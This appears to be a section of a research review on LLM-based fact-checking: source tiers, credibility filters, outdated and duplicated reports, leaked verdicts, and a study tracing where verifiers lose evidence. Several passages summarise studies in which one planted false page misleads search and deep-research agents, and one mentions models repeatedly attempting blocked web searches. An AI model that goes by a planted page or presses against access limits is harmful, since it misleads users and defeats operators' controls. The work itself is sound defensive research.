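In these two systems, the software decides when to send a query to outside sources. A research group with unpublished results may not want that. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant that a group runs on its own machines. It has three tiers of sources: the group's own collection (about 68,500 papers in this case), public databases of scholarly papers, and the open web.

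A setting that the model can't change opens only the local tier, the local and scholarly tiers, or all three. When the researchers closed the outside tiers, the models kept trying to search the web, and the software blocked every call. The setting restricts searches much more firmly than the list of trusted sites in the Icelandic service's prompt, which had only a weak effect.

One search call covers all the open tiers, so the system chooses between sources when it ranks the results. Fischer and colleagues argue that ranking by a single similarity score does not work, because a search-optimised list article may match the query as closely as a paper in *Nature*. Web pages are also so numerous that they would crowd out other results. The team therefore reserves three places for web results and four for scholarly ones, so that web pages compete only with each other. Outside results must also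 reach a similarity of 0.62. The team set this threshold using just 30 results, and other groups would have to reset it for their own collections.

The test used 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers that were all in the local collection. Qwen3.8-27B answered 38.7% correctly from memory, 66.3% with the local tier and 87.4% with all three tiers. When it gave an answer, it was right 92% of the time with the local tier and 95% with all three. Closing the outside tiers therefore mainly made the model abstain more often, on 28% of questions instead of 8%.

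The abstentions are surprising because the collection held the source paper for every question. The local search must often have missed the paper or the relevant passage. Opening the outside tiers turned 41 of the 55 abstentions into correct answers, so an operator who closes the web loses a way to recover when the local search fails. The experiment compared open and closed tiers, so it does not show whether the reserved places help. It also measured answers to questions rather than verdicts on claims.

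### Checking the link and the outlet

After a search returns a list of links, the verifier has to decide which to open. In *EMULATE* (Hong, Luo and Wan, 2025), a model sorts the links by relevance and credibility, using only their titles, web addresses and snippets, as a person scanning a results page would. The system opens at most two links per query.

Removing this step lowered the F1 for false claims from 0.68 to 0.57 on a set of 233 claims and from 0.71 to 0.68 on a set of 631. The F1 over both labels, weighted by how common each label is, fell from 0.85 to 0.80 on the first set and from 0.85 to 0.83 on the second. Sorting the links evidently helped, but the model judged relevance and credibility together, so the gain may have had little to do with credibility.

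Such a check can lower the ranking of a site that the model knows to be unreliable, or of a page on the wrong topic. It cannot detect an error in the body of the page, because the model hasn't read that text yet. It also depends on text that the publisher controls, since the publisher of a false page writes its title and can choose an address that looks respectable.

Another approach is to look up the publisher. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site whose reviewers grade news outlets. Their verifier keeps outlets rated at least "mostly factual" and drops those with a strong political leaning. For sites without a rating, it considers signs such as a .edu, .gov or .org address, the site's age, and whether scientific databases list the source. A .org address is weak evidence, since anyone can register one.

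Only 9.6% of the links for HoVer's simplest claims passed the filter, compared with more than 86% for two other datasets. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the web contains many unreliable sources. But one of those two datasets, FEVEROUS, also consists of claims based on Wikipedia, so it is odd that its links should be so much more reliable. The ratings cover few foreign or specialist sites, and the filter may have discarded many pages because nobody had rated them.

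They did not compare verdicts with and without the filter. The whole system had a macro-F1 of 0.600 on those HoVer claims, compared with 0.595 for an older method without a credibility check.

The evidence is stronger for telling the model about each outlet when sources disagree. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions with contradictory evidence from outlets of differing credibility. Models handled these conflicts poorly, but did significantly better when given background information about each outlet.

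Checking an outlet's record can catch an unreliable site, but it doesn't show whether an individual article is accurate. It lets through a good newspaper's mistake and rejects an accurate report in a partisan paper. It also doesn't show whether a page is out of date or whether five outlets are repeating the same story.

### False and planted pages

Some people deliberately write false pages for search tools to find. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured the damage one such page can do. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites and asked models 587 questions about them. Because the people and events were invented, the models could not answer from internal knowledge. In half of the runs, the first search returned one detailed false article as its top result.

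| | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false page at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The models could run unlimited searches, and several truthful articles contradicted the false one, but the models rarely took advantage of this. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 searches and page visits per question without the false page and 6.6 with it, and the models' confidence stayed high. Checking for a second source would often have exposed the false statements, because they typically appeared in only one article.

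These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The prompt included no warning about unreliable pages, and the figures for people come from a small sample in one of the worlds. The invented setting is also harder than most fact-checking, where a model may notice that a page contradicts what it knows. But when a claim is about an obscure village or a new event, a model has little more knowledge to check a page against than these models had.

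More elaborate research agents, which search at length and write a report, can also be misled. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that a single misleading document raised the average rate at which they adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Instructions to verify evidence throughout, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, lowered the rate, but not to zero.

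*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives little reason to expect that such pages can be filtered out by their tone. One false passage that was relevant to the question lowered models' accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and its length and rhetorical style made little difference. Irrelevant passages, whether true or false, usually did little harm.

A page can mislead even when everything in it is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. No check of the source would catch this, because the source is accurate. The verifier has to compare the passage with the claim, including the year, place and group of people each refers to.

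A test of whether a system resists false pages needs true claims as well as false ones. ToE's largest lead was on a set of 200 claims designed to mislead, where it scored 64% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the next best method scored 40%. Every claim in that set is false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%.

### Outdated pages

Credibility checks tend to miss outdated pages, because these pages were usually right when they were written and may come from excellent publishers. Better retrieval doesn't solve the problem. *HoH* (2025) found that search methods returned outdated passages more than half of the time, and that the methods best at finding current passages were also best at finding outdated ones. This makes sense because the old and new versions of a fact use nearly the same words. Outdated passages also harmed models' answers far more than merely distracting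 passages did.

A verifier has to find a passage that answers the question and is still up to date. The test set in *FRESCO* (2026) includes outdated passages that contain an answer and current passages that don't, so a verifier that ranks only by relevance or only by date can choose the wrong one. When it finds an outdated passage, it may need a separate search for whatever replaced it.

### Copies of one report

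Several sources are better evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose a news report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 75%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raise the probability to 96%. If all three are copies of one news agency's story, the probability should stay at 75%.

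Models give repetition too much weight. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models normally preferred information from a government source to conflicting information from social media. But when the social media version appeared twice, they preferred it, even if both copies came from the same account. Telling the models to pay attention to credibility and repetition weakened this effect but did not restore their original preference.

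A model's internal knowledge offers some protection against false reports, but not on unfamiliar subjects. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested model judges on statements about invented people, giving them up to ten identical reports attributed to different outlets. The judges accepted false statements at nearly the same rate as true ones because they had almost no other information.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies for double counting, including removing duplicates, telling the model to count each source once, and discounting evidence that overlaps. Some verifiers already do part of this. Munin merges the preprint and published version of a paper by comparing their identifiers and titles. ToE labels each document as an original report or a republication. EMULATE drops any page that adds nothing to the evidence it already has, which removes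 copies but also discards confirmation from independent sources.

Identical text is easy to detect, but it is much harder to recognise that two differently worded articles rely on the same press release. To find this out, a verifier may have to trace each report to the person or document it quotes.

### Leaked fact-checks

A search for a well-known claim often returns an article in which a professional has already checked it. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether the claim is true, but it is *leakage* when a researcher is measuring how well a verifier weighs evidence, because the verifier can copy the verdict.

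In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) measured the effect with Politi-Fact-Only, a set of 2,982 PolitiFact claims spread evenly over five labels from true to false. The evidence for each claim is PolitiFact's own article, from which they removed by hand every sentence that revealed the verdict or contained the fact-checker's commentary.

One claim is that a photo shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The original article states that the post misrepresents an old picture and that "this photo doesn't show it". Without those sentences, the article still reports that a photographer took the picture in February 2021 in Fort Worth, Texas, where 133 vehicles had crashed after freezing rain. A model can still reach the right verdict, but it has to compare the two places.

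The models' macro-F1 was 11.39% lower on average with the edited evidence. Leakage probably explains much of this drop, though the editing may also have removed some useful explanation. Shukla and colleagues cut about 25% of the text for false claims but only 10% for true ones, which suggests that fact-checkers comment more when they refute a claim. Working from the edited articles is still easier than a real search, because PolitiFact's staff had already found the relevant facts. Someone who saw only the Indiana post, for example, would not know to look in Fort Worth.

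On the open web, researchers try to block leaked verdicts, as OpenFC does with its date and site filters, but blocking can also remove useful evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and any snippet with words such as "fact-check" or "debunk", and was left with no evidence for 667 claims. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) found that a similar filter often wrongly removed fact-checks of related but different claims, as well as articles that merely discussed fake news. Such a filter can also miss an ordinary news story that repeats a fact-checker's conclusion in other words.

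Leakage is a particular concern for ToE because it can search PolitiFact, and three of its four test sets use original or rewritten versions of claims that PolitiFact had checked. Some of its accuracy may come from finding PolitiFact's published verdicts.

### When a local guideline and a newer page disagree

Suppose a hospital uses a verifier to check the claim that antibiotic A is the recommended first treatment for a simple bladder infection. The hospital's 2023 guideline recommends A, but a 2026 web page recommends antibiotic B.

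The guideline may be more reliable because named experts approved it and the hospital is accountable for it. It may also differ from advice elsewhere for a good reason, since bacteria in one region can resist a drug that still works in another. The web page could be wrong, be about different patients or repeat someone else's mistake.

The reason to prefer the web page is that medical advice changes and hospitals do not always update their documents promptly. The guideline may be out of date even though it closely matches the claim. If A no longer works against most infections, relying on the guideline could harm patients.

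A rough calculation shows how much depends on who published the page. Assume a 10% chance that the recommendation has changed since 2023, and an 80% chance that the search would find a page recommending B if it had. The search could also find such a page if nothing had changed, and this is much more likely with some publishers than with others:

| Publisher of the newer page | Chance of finding it if nothing has changed | Resulting chance that the advice has changed |
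|---|---|---|
| The national body that issues such guidelines | 1% | 90% |
| A general health site | 5% | 64% |
| An anonymous blog | 30% | 23% |

For the health site, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64. These inputs are invented, but they show why neither "trust the local document" nor "trust the newest page" works as a general rule. If the guideline were old enough for the chance of a change to be 50%, the same health site would raise that chance to 94%.

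At 64%, the verifier should check whether both sources are about the same patients and the same country before choosing between them, and then search for the current version of the national guideline. If that version recommends B for everyone, and the hospital has no local reason to differ, the verdict is "refuted". If the web page turns out to be about patients with kidney disease, the sources don't conflict and the verifier can still rely on the guideline. If the claim is only about what this hospital recommends, the hospital's guideline settles it, whatever the web page says.

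"Conflicting evidence" is the right verdict if, for example, two national medical societies currently give different advice for the same patients. The blog's disagreement with the guideline isn't enough on its own, because anyone could then block a "supported" verdict by publishing a page. If the verifier can't establish whether the guideline is still in force, "not enough information" is the better verdict.

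The verifier built by Trinh and colleagues has only two labels, so it returns "not supported" both when the evidence conflicts and when there is too little of it.

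## When retrieval does not deliver the evidence

When a verifier wrongly returns "not enough information", the natural suspicion is that its search failed. But a verifier can lose evidence, or fail to benefit from it, at five points between the source and the verdict:

1. The evidence is not in the *store*, the collection that the verifier searches.
2. It is in the store, but no search returns it.
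3. A search returns it, but it does not get into the evidence packet.
4. It is in the packet, but the judge draws the wrong conclusion.
5. The judge reaches the right verdict, but a later rule overturns it.

Better queries can recover evidence that earlier searches missed, but they can't help if the store lacks the page or the judge has misread it. An agent can also fail to open relevant pages that its search returned. *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, a 2026 paper on search agents, gives an example in which the correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. The agent's search returned three of the four pages with the necessary evidence, but the agent instead opened parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

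Pavlíček and colleagues studied where a verifier loses evidence, which its accuracy does not show. Using Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, they followed the evidence for 293 claims from the store to the verdict. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to mislead verifiers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. At each stage, they checked whether the passages contained complete evidence, meaning everything the benchmark's annotators had relied on.

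### Small stores, where the evidence is easy to find

Searching was almost trivial in the first run because each store held only material that the annotators had pointed to: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer items for each AVeriTeC claim. One search returns up to 40 candidates, enough to cover most or all of a store, so nearly all remaining errors must come from later steps.

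A single hybrid search put complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The controllers that can search again had almost nothing left to find:

| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Sufficiency gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question list | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
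| Dependency plan | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

The extra searches brought no consistent gain, but the lower scores on FEVER 2.0 do not show that they did harm. For 273 of the 293 claims, the gate sent the judge exactly the same request as the single pass. Compared with the single pass, the gate and the question list together switched 22 verdicts between right and wrong, but in 21 of these cases the judge had received an identical request.

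When the researchers repeated the single pass on all 293 claims, the judge gave a different verdict on 20. They had switched off random variation in the model's choice of words, so identical requests should have produced identical replies. The server's reuse of stored intermediate results may be the cause, though they did not isolate it. They advise against treating a difference of four points or less between two methods as an advantage for either.

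The dependency plan's loss of 14 to 23 points is too large to dismiss in this way. With so many required formats, 58 of its 293 checks failed to complete properly. These count as errors even where the judge had returned a verdict. A larger model might keep to the formats better, so the result doesn't rule out planning.

A baseline that always answers "refuted" would have scored 66% on this AVeriTeC sample, slightly more than the single pass. On balanced accuracy, which gives the four labels equal weight, the single pass scored 57.6%, while the baseline would have scored 25%.

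### Abstentions that only look like failed searches

The most common error in the small stores was to answer "not enough information" when the annotators had labelled the claim supported or refuted. The single pass did this for 34 claims. For 33 of them the packet contained complete evidence, so another search could not have added anything the annotators had used. The judge abstained in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a *validation rule* changed to "not enough information".

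Validation rules are checks that a program applies to the judge's reply, to stop verdicts that no passage backs up. This verifier has four:

- *Stance alignment*: a "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge has marked as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- *Coverage*: for a "supported" verdict, the judge must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
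- *Conflict declaration*: the judge must answer "conflicting evidence" if it has marked passages on both sides, and may not give that verdict otherwise.
- *Attribution review*: if the claim contains a reporting phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

A verdict that fails a rule becomes "not enough information". Across the 293 claims this happened 24 times:

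| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right verdict lost | Right verdict gained | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two Wikipedia benchmarks, the rules added one correct verdict overall. On AVeriTeC, they reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65, mostly because of the attribution review. One AVeriTeC claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County had been declared as of March 11, 2020. The judge correctly refuted it, using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the review, which withheld the verdict. Another claim was that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states, and the program mistook the noun "states" for a verb of reporting.

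Rules about numbers can fail in a similar way. The same research group's *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested a procedure in which some model calls propose quotations, another audits them, and a program derives the verdict. The program accepted a numerical comparison only if the claim stated the period it covered. The claim about tourism's share of Kenya's GDP gives no period, and all six versions of the procedure abstained on it, although three ordinary judges refuted it.

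The judge's own 15 abstentions have a different cause. Pavlíček and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort them into types, and no independent reader checked the result. In most cases, the judge seems to have abstained because the evidence lacked an explicit statement, where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, given evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film, it did not conclude that the film is not horror. This is defensible, since a film can be both, just as a Colombian singer can also be Canadian. It is harder to defend the judge's abstention when it could have calculated a percentage from two counts in the evidence.

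On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence traced the story to a satirical or fake news site. The annotators took this as refuting the claim, but the judge did not accept it, on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow for such differences in AVeriTeC, where written justifications may draw on common sense beyond the retrieved evidence. More searching will not settle the disagreement, so the designer has to decide which inferences to permit and state them in the judge's prompt.

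### The Labor Day claim

One FEVER claim asserts that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The verifier handled it as follows:

1. The search returned the sentence the annotators had used, which states that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The sentence reached the judge in the packet.
3. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting.
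4. In the field for its verdict, the judge had put "supported".
5. The stance-alignment rule found no supporting passage behind this verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

The final verdict is wrong, but the search worked, and so did the rule, which kept the verifier from passing a false claim as supported. Someone who saw only the verdict might wrongly blame the search and add more searches.

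The rule could only abstain, but the program could have derived the correct verdict, "refuted", from the judge's mark on the passage. The small stores produced five such contradictions, and this repair would have given the right verdict in all five. In a separate test with ten judges, it would have been right in 19 of 27 cases. That is better than abstaining every time, but in the other eight cases it would have given a definite verdict that was wrong.

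The order of the fields may contribute to the contradiction. The prompt printed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* puts the verdict before the reasoning, so the model generates a label before it generates the argument. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that wrote their reasoning first, and their verdicts copied the conclusion already reached in prose. Moving the verdict to the end might therefore remove the contradiction, but neither paper tested this change.

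### Ten judges, the same evidence

To test whether these problems were limited to one small model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same packets for all 293 claims. The judges came from eight model families and had between 9 and 122 billion parameters. This test used an earlier version of the prompt and left out the attribution review.

Every judge abstained on some claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The counts ranged from 17 of 215, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 82. The Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28. The judges tended to abstain on the same claims. At least seven abstained on each of 26 claims, while none abstained on 76 others. The researchers did not trace whether these packets held complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

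In this test, the judges produced most of the 476 abstentions, and the rules produced 85. But the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and added only 22. Their net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for one judge to a loss of 15 for another, which often reported too little coverage for its "supported" verdicts. An operator who changes the judge should therefore measure the effect of the rules again.

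The group's other experiment confirms that a larger judge is not always better. The judges received 300 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge got 186 right, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156. The larger model's definite verdicts were right slightly more often (81% against 75%), but it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. The group had developed the prompt with the smaller model, so a prompt written for the larger one might close the gap.

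### The full collections

The second run of the main study checked the same 293 claims against much larger stores. For both FEVER sets, the store was a complete Wikipedia snapshot of 5.4 million pages, split into 20.8 million passages. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of archived web pages, with 72,768 documents in total. The second run kept the same model and limits but left out the dependency plan.

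| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, small stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Single pass, full stores | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Sufficiency gate, full stores | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question list, full stores | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent, full stores | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

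The single pass lost 17 to 29 points across the three benchmarks. Each benchmark had about 100 claims, so the size of each loss is uncertain (on FEVER, the 95% interval is 10 to 30 points), but all three losses are clearly above zero.

For claims with annotated evidence, the next table shows where the single pass first lost it when the final verdict was wrong:

| What happened | Errors, small stores | Errors, full stores |
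|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| In the packet but misjudged | 46 | 20, together with the next row |
| Judged correctly but overturned by a rule | 10 | |
| Check did not complete | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

In the small stores, the judge had received complete evidence in 56 of the 62 errors. In the full stores, the packet was missing some of the evidence in 68 of the 90 errors. The missing evidence did not necessarily cause the wrong verdict, because other passages might have been enough to settle the claim.

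On Wikipedia, missing evidence explains little of the loss. The number of errors on claims with annotated evidence was 27 in both runs. Nearly all of the fall came from claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information":

| Correct verdicts | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66 claims) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34 claims) | 24 | 6 |
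| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62 claims) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31 claims) | 25 | 8 |

Abstaining on these claims was easy with the small stores, which contained nothing on the subject for 39 of the 65. The full snapshot has pages on the subject, and the judge usually treated them as enough to decide the claim. Of its 51 errors on these claims, 48 were "supported" or "refuted" verdicts. Nobody checked whether the judge had found evidence that the annotators missed, so some of these verdicts may be right.

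The group's other experiment illustrates how related text can mislead. The researchers removed the real evidence for 300 claims and left only passages written for other claims. The small judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them. With the same model in every role, the procedure that proposes and audits quotations judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals to be refuted, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

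Of those 43 verdicts, 27 matched the annotators' label, so the judge may have relied on useful passages or on what it learned in training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that verifiers often keep their verdict after the evidence for it is removed, and attributed this partly to knowledge from training. This might also explain why the single pass got as many supported and refuted Wikipedia claims right in the full stores, although the packet held complete evidence for 109 of them instead of 127.

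AVeriTeC is harder to interpret because the two runs measured different things. The small stores held the annotators' answers, written with the verdict in mind, and all of a claim's answers reached the packet for 99 of 100 claims. The full stores held the text of web pages, and evidence counted as complete if the packet had at least one passage from every page the annotators had cited, even if it was the wrong paragraph. This was true for 6 of 99 claims.

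For 60 of those 99 claims, at least one cited page was missing from the collection. Some pages may be missing because of how the benchmark's organisers gathered them. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that a weak scraper left many stored documents empty, though the organisers later released an updated collection.

Missing pages cannot explain the whole loss in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the store, and from 63.3% to 38.3% on the 60 with a page missing. Having the pages in the store helped little when the search seldom retrieved all of them. The validation rules also did more harm with real web pages, where they removed 14 correct AVeriTeC verdicts and produced one correct verdict.

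### More searching in the full collections

With the full Wikipedia store, the single pass failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 claims, although the store contained all of it. The sufficiency gate completed the evidence for one of these claims. The question list completed it for five but lost it for two others. The list changed the packet the judge received for about four claims in five. Over all three benchmarks, the list corrected 18 of the single pass's errors and introduced 16 new ones.

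The tool agent's behavior changed the most on the harder task. It reached its step limit on 103 of the 293 claims, up from 11 with the small stores. On AVeriTeC it scored six points more than the single pass, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. The intervals for its four-point gain on FEVER and five-point loss on FEVER 2.0 also include zero.

The agent scored better than the single pass even though it found complete annotated evidence for fewer claims on the two Wikipedia benchmarks. It found this evidence for 98 claims and kept it in the packet for 85, while the single pass retrieved it for 111 and kept it for 109. On FEVER, the agent's advantage was mostly in abstaining, with 12 correct "not enough information" verdicts to the single pass's 6.

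The researchers had also used these 293 claims while developing the system, which may have affected the results. They therefore tested the single pass and the tool agent on 714 new claims, 216 from FEVER and 498 from FEVER 2.0:

| 714 new claims, full Wikipedia | Single pass | Tool agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.7% | 54.2% |
| Model calls per claim | about 1 | 8.8 |
| Complete evidence in the packet (488 claims with evidence) | 309 | 233 |
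| Correct on "not enough information" claims (238) | 67 | 90 |
| Correct on supported and refuted claims (476) | 331 | 297 |

The agent's 1.5-point deficit could be due to chance (interval −5.2 to +2.1), but a gain of much more than two points on claims of this kind is unlikely. The agent again abstained correctly more often and did worse on claims that needed a definite verdict. The researchers did not repeat the AVeriTeC test on new claims, so a six-point gain there remains possible.

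The sufficiency gate did slightly better in a further run. In the main comparison, the server had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour, which may have added to the random changes in verdicts, so the team repeated the full-store test on the 293 claims with one copy of the model loaded throughout. This time the gate corrected seven errors and introduced one, a gain of one to four points per benchmark, but it needed more than twice as many model calls. The question list and the tool agent still showed no clear gain. Checking whether the evidence is sufficient may therefore help a little, but it recovered only a small part of what the verifier had lost in moving to the full stores.

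### Does a better search give a better verdict?

The case for a more elaborate search rests on four premises:

1. The store contains evidence that the first search missed.
2. Further searching finds it.
3. The evidence then reaches the judge.
4. The judge reads it correctly, and no rule overturns the verdict.

If all four hold, better searching should improve the verdict. In the study, different premises failed in different conditions:

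| Condition | Where the argument breaks down |
|---|---|
| Small stores | The first search had missed almost nothing, and most errors came from the judge or the rules. |
| Full Wikipedia, gate and question list | The store had more to offer, but the extra searches seldom found it. |
| Full Wikipedia, tool agent | The agent found complete evidence less often than a single search, and left some of it out of the packet. |
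| Full AVeriTeC collections | For 60 of 99 claims the store lacked a cited page. For most of the rest, the searches did not retrieve every cited page. |

The argument also depends on decisive evidence existing. When the right verdict is "not enough information", retrieving more text on the subject may only give the judge more to misread.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested some of these premises with larger models. Two search agents received difficult questions along with a wrong answer that the model itself had produced earlier. Returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of documents containing the answer that the agents retrieved by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to +6.

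The researchers then put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of these runs. Placing the decisive passage directly in the model's input worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. This part of the experiment used only about 25 questions per model.

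In other systems, a larger share of errors occurs because the search never finds the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents, all built on larger models than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. On 366 questions, agents answered correctly 74% of the time when they had retrieved a document containing the answer, and 2% of the time when they had not. For five of the six agents, more than half of the errors occurred when the agent had never retrieved such a document.

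The type of task may explain part of the contrast with fact-checking. A verifier choosing among three or four labels can pick the right one without the right evidence, but an agent that has to name an obscure person is unlikely to guess correctly. In *CIVI* (2026), which tested ten models on questions about civic information, 34.5% of errors came from not searching and 37.6% from searches that missed the authoritative source.

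The balance also depends on which failures researchers include. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,243 failed searches and found that poor handling of candidate answers was the most common cause, at 27%. They kept only failures that a reader could explain from the agent's log, which may have excluded many cases where the decisive page never appeared.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran all their controllers on one small model, in closed collections, and most of their comparisons could not detect a gain of a few points, so their results do not show that stronger agents gain nothing from searching more. The method of tracing the evidence is still useful for any verifier. An operator can take claims that the verifier got wrong and give the judge the known evidence directly. If the verdict is still wrong, the operator should compare the judge's reply before and after the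 rules are applied. If the verdict becomes right, the operator should check whether the evidence was in the store, the search results and the packet.

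## Knowing when to stop searching

Pavlíček and colleagues could tell whether a packet was complete because annotators had already marked the evidence for each claim. A deployed verifier has no such annotations, so after every search it has to estimate whether the evidence is sufficient, and then either give a verdict or search again.

### What counts as enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient for a question if its information allows a plausible, definite answer. The reader may combine facts but may not invent connections. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, a passage stating only that his mother was born in New York is not sufficient. The set becomes sufficient if other passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

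A program can apply this definition during a search because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 human-labelled test cases. Passages can meet the definition and still be false, so a verifier also has to assess its sources.

Evidence is sufficient for a verifier when it justifies a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence". Joren and colleagues count passages that contradict each other as insufficient, but a verifier can label them "conflicting evidence".

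To check the claim that the guitarist who replaced Steve Clark in Def Leppard was born in England, the verifier has to find out who replaced Clark and where that person was born. Suppose the first search finds that Def Leppard are a rock band from Sheffield, England, that Clark died in 1991, and that Vivian Campbell replaced him in 1992.

These passages are relevant and settle the first part of the claim. The model's confidence in the second part may also be high, since the band is English. But no passage gives Campbell's birthplace, so the evidence is insufficient. One more search would show that he was born in Belfast, Northern Ireland, and that the claim is false. If the budget does not allow another search, the verifier should abstain.

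*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made this kind of error. The agent identified a guitarist as Vivian Campbell but did not look up his nationality, and answered with the band's instead.

Answering "supported" after the first search would be *premature stopping*, which means giving a definite verdict after some searching but without enough evidence. Qi and colleagues call this "under-search", but this report uses that term only for relying on internal knowledge when a search was needed. The difference matters to a designer because requiring one search prevents under-search but doesn't prevent a model from stopping too soon afterwards.

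The opposite failure is a loop in which the model keeps searching without learning anything new. In the small stores that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 99 of the tool agent's 193 runs on Wikipedia claims ended because the agent repeated an action.

### Stopping rules

Most verifiers use one or more of four rules:

| Rule | The search ends when | Typical failure | On the Def Leppard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
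| Stated confidence | the model reports that it is sure | it is sure for reasons unrelated to the evidence | it assumes that an English band has an English guitarist |
| Sufficiency check | a model judges that the passages settle the claim | it accepts passages on the right subject | it sees the band, the guitarist and England, and misses the gap |
| Repeated queries | new queries or results resemble earlier ones | it gives up when only the wording was poor | two searches for the band's line-up end the run before anyone asks about Belfast |
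| Fixed budget | the allowed searches run out | the limit has nothing to do with the claim | a limit of one is too low, and a limit of ten may waste eight |

The sufficiency check is the only rule that tests whether the evidence is enough to judge the claim, but how well it works depends on how the designer words it. The model is less likely to overlook missing evidence if it has to list each part of the claim and name a passage for each. In this example, it would find a passage for "Campbell replaced Clark" but none for "Campbell was born in England", so it would know to search for Campbell's birthplace next.

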